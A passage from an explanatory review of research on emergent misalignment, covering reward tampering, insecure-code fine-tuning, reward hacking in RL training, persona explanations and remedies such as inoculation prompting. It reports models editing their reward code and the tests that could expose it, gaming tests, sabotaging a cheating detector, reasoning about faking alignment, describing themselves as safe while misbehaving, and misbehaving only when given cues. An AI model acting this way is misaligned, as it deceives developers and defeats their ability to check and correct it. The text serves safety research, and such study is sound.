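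In an early demonstration, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, each through worse conduct than the last. The first task rewarded it for agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one for altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then tested it on a final task that they had kept out of training, in which it could change the code that calculated its reward.

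After training on the earlier steps, the model changed that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In seven of the 45, it also altered the tests that might have exposed the change. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Denison and colleagues then retrained the first model to stop gaming the early tasks, which reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

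The model did something nobody had trained it to do, although the rate was low and the researchers had designed the series of escalating tasks themselves. The model is also several generations old.

### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the security flaw. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised tyrants, gave dangerous advice or expressed hostility towards people. They called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

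The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight after seeing which questions produced interesting behaviour. So the 6% is the better guide to how far the misconduct had spread.

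Betley and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on the same flawed code, but with users requesting insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. This copy did not become broadly misaligned. Both copies had learned to write insecure code, so the code alone could not explain the effect. The difference was that the new requests changed what writing such code implied about the assistant.

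### Cheating in a company's own training tasks

Betley and colleagues wrote their bad examples on purpose. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the same effect in ordinary training. They chose programming tasks from the company's real training that a model could pass by cheating. They described some ways of cheating to a model, either in its instructions or in documents it trained on beforehand, then rewarded it whenever its programs passed the tests. The model learned to make faulty programs appear to pass.

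As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. In half of its responses to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training, which used human feedback on chat requests. Afterwards it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. The model could earn full reward in this training by behaving well only in conversation, just as the CoinRun agent could by always running to the right. The chat tests resembled the training, so they did not reveal the remaining misconduct. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better.

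### Replications and failures to replicate

Researchers have since repeated both experiments on other models, with mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on either insecure or secure code, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large models, became significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs. Three others did so in one run. Across the whole set, larger models were more susceptible.

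Whether misconduct spreads depends on the training material as well as the model's size. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in a model with only 14 billion parameters by training it on risky financial advice. Small models may generalise more broadly from bad advice than from bad code.

The results for cheating vary even more. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave 103 programming problems to Llama 3.3 70B. The tests were incorrect, so an honest solution would fail. In some runs the model learned to cheat and misconduct rose at the same time, while misconduct stayed level in the runs where it did not learn to cheat.

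Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They found that the cheating was consistent but the wider misconduct was not. One small model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of questions like those Betley and colleagues had used. Its average across the tests, 12.8%, does not show this difference.

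Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that misconduct barely spread. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on varied programming tasks, and both learned to cheat, including on some new kinds of task. Training produced no sign of wider misconduct on the six tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since they developed it when the researchers fine-tuned them directly on examples of misconduct.

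The results may differ because Yudelson and Ivanov left the models to discover cheating for themselves, while the other three groups first described the methods to the models. A description may lead a model to treat many separate tricks as one thing, "reward hacking", which is linked to untrustworthy AI in the text it learned from. But the studies also used different models and tasks, and Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their training may have been too weak. Training one model on the same tasks with and without the descriptions would test this explanation.

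### What the training implies about the agent

The leading explanation is that a model infers from its training what kind of agent it is supposed to be. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this in detail. A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, which requires simulating many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one character, the assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

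Suppose the odds are initially 99 to 1 that the assistant is honest rather than malicious. An honest programmer leaves an unmentioned flaw in 1% of programs, and a malicious one in 50%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after two of them the odds are about 25 to 1 that the assistant is malicious. If the user asked for flawed code to teach a class, an honest programmer would supply it as readily as a malicious one, so the odds wouldn't change. This would explain why the legitimate reason made such a difference.

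Studies of models' internal activity support part of this account. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger after training on wrong answers. In ordinary text, the same pattern was most active during quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced misconduct. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open models. They traced these patterns to web pages about villains and domination, and raised misalignment to as much as 62% by strengthening a single pattern.

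In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) located such a pattern before any harmful training. Nadaf gave a model identical replies, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking that difference throughout harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. However, blocking the difference also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, which makes the absence of wider misconduct less surprising.

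These experiments show that activity associated with bad characters can cause broad misconduct, but not that the model settles on one bad character. Several findings suggest that it doesn't. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad material and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one.

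| Training material | Chose the misaligned description | Gave a harmful answer at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% of questions |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The models in the last three rows behaved badly but described themselves as good. A developer who relied on their descriptions would have judged them safe.

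Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training breaks down the good character instead of installing a bad one. When they asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times, most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Most could also no longer tell their own writing from another model's. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) similarly reports that misaligned models gave more extreme and less consistent answers when they answered questionnaires as various characters. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some internal patterns weaken during harmful training, and that restoring them can bring good conduct back. A model could also lose much of its old character and move towards a worse one at the same time.

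Giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code, a control central to the account, has not always reduced misalignment either. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and training on the same code with a legitimate reason led to them 4.5–8.0% of the time. Nadaf found a small difference in the expected direction in the first step of training, but it did not show up in the model's later answers. These rates are low and come from one model, so they weaken the account without refuting it.

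Timing is another difficulty. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before they became misaligned. If a few flawed programs were enough to change the character a model inferred, as in the example with the odds, misalignment should have appeared early. Training may change the inferred character much more slowly than that calculation implies, or continued training on a task the model has already learned may do separate damage. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises existing explanations for relying on complicated and subjectively defined changes to a model's internal activity. Researchers still don't know why narrow training has such broad effects.

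### Telling the model that the shortcut is permitted

If cheating spreads because it implies that the agent is dishonest, developers can try to change what it implies. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. A model that takes the shortcut is then following instructions, so it has less reason to act like a dishonest agent in other tasks.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced wider misconduct by 75–90%, even though the model cheated in over 99% of attempts. Anthropic has used the method in its real training. Jose and Stastny replicated the result with models that learned to cheat but scored about the same for misconduct as models that had never learned to. Golechha and colleagues' results were less clear. In two of their tests, models trained with such instructions showed the most misconduct.

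The method does not stop a model from cheating during training, so the model may learn less about how to do the task properly. Developers also have to remove the permission afterwards and hope that the cheating stops. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time with an added instruction and almost never without it. Developers want this, but it also means that anything resembling the instruction can still trigger the cheating.

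Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this weakness in several remedies. They asked models ordinary questions, then asked them again with a cue that resembled the harmful training, such as a request to format the answer as code. These are the rates of misaligned answers:

| Training | Without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
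| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 good conversations | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a legitimate reason | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing in good examples mostly hid the misconduct, whereas adding them afterwards removed nearly all of it. The last row also qualifies the original control, where the legitimate reason that seemed to prevent the misconduct had partly made it conditional on the context. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

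Inoculation prompts can become cues for misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that called for them. When they later repeated the instruction but asked about other subjects, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if the wrong answers in training had come from another model, and 11.6% if they were its own. After training on another model's answers, GPT-4.1 could misbehave even when told to answer trivia correctly. Training a model on its own responses, as reinforcement learning does, therefore reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

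### Protection before and during training

Developers cannot explicitly permit a shortcut they do not know about, so a way to protect a model in advance would be useful. Jose and Stastny tried this by training Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to expose faults in tests. The model then expressed approval of cheating and defended that view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it scored higher for misconduct (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than models that had not seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

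Training on documents did work when the association it taught was new. A model trained on documents that linked cheating to judging acts by their consequences gave more answers that judged acts this way after it learned to cheat. Li and colleagues' cheese experiment similarly attached a new explanation to a preference. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. Their corpus was small compared with a company's full training, so a larger one might override such links.

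Better early training has not protected models either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose initial training included different material about AI. Some behaved better than others at first, but all four became misaligned after narrow training on bad advice. By contrast, the first goals of Brown and Young's maze agents continued to influence them after later training.

Tagade and colleagues had more success with a remedy based on their idea of a weakened character. Before the harmful training, they taught models to pick out their own summary when it was paired with one by another model. Of the preparations they compared, this was the only one that never made misconduct substantially worse, although it was not always the most effective. Training models on the same task with randomly assigned answers made later misconduct worse.

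A simpler remedy is to stop training earlier. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned, stopping in time would have prevented the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This may not help with cheating, since misconduct in Jose and Stastny's models rose as soon as they learned to cheat. Stopping early also depends on tests that detect misconduct, and a developer who tested with only ordinary questions could stop too late.

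The most direct remedy is to fix the tests so that cheating earns nothing. This works when developers find every fault, but models can still learn to cheat from small oversights. *Countdown-Code* found that models picked up cheating when just 1% of their training examples contained it, and that later reinforcement learning amplified the cheating and spread it to other tasks.

### Whether good conduct spreads as readily

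OpenAI's researchers found that a little further training restored good conduct. They took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 120 examples, it gave no misaligned answers on their test. The later conference paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reports that a few hundred harmless examples restore good conduct.

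This shows that good conduct can recover, but not that it spreads. GPT-4o had behaved well before it was trained on the insecure code, so the new examples may only have undone a recent and shallow change. Tagade and colleagues' results support this reading. Any of four kinds of further training reduced GPT-4.1's average misconduct score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. One of the four consisted of general knowledge questions, so training on ethics was evidently unnecessary.

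Superficial features of the examples can also make a model appear to recover quickly. When Rao and colleagues trained a misaligned model on sound financial advice, misconduct fell sharply within 40 examples, and the model then seemed hard to misalign again. But the sound advice was much longer than the risky advice. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

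Better evidence comes from training that tries to improve a model beyond its starting point. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on narrow safety examples, written to fit one of several ethical theories, improved conduct on a wide range of other safety tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues got broad improvements from varied conversations, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found that narrow examples of resisting temptation did little without ethical reasoning. Good conduct can therefore spread, but how far seems to depend heavily on the examples.

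There is reason to expect bad conduct to influence a model more than good conduct does, because dishonest people also do ordinary good work, so such work reveals little about character. In the example with the odds, an honest programmer writes a sound program 99% of the time and a malicious programmer does so 50% of the time. Each sound program therefore only about doubles the odds of honesty, and it would take six to offset one flawed program. Yet in OpenAI's experiment, 120 secure programs outweighed 6,000 insecure ones, which would be impossible by this calculation. Either training gives much more weight to recent examples than the calculation does, or the recovery did not depend on inferring a character.

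A fair comparison of how far good and bad conduct spread would start with a model that misbehaves in perhaps 30% of tests, because one that almost never misbehaves has little room to improve. Researchers would train one copy on good conduct and another on bad conduct in the same narrow field, using the same number of examples of the same length. Both sets of examples should also reveal equally much about character. If the bad examples show an assistant hiding a flaw, the good ones should show an assistant admitting a serious mistake that nobody would have noticed, because merely writing sound code reveals less about its character.

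A third copy would train on neutral examples, to show how much any further training changes conduct. Researchers would then test all three copies in conversations and agent tasks, with and without cues from training. They would measure ability separately, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate can change with the judge and can confuse misconduct with a general loss of ability. If the good copy improved only on questions that resembled its training while the bad copy got worse everywhere, bad conduct would have spread more readily than good conduct.
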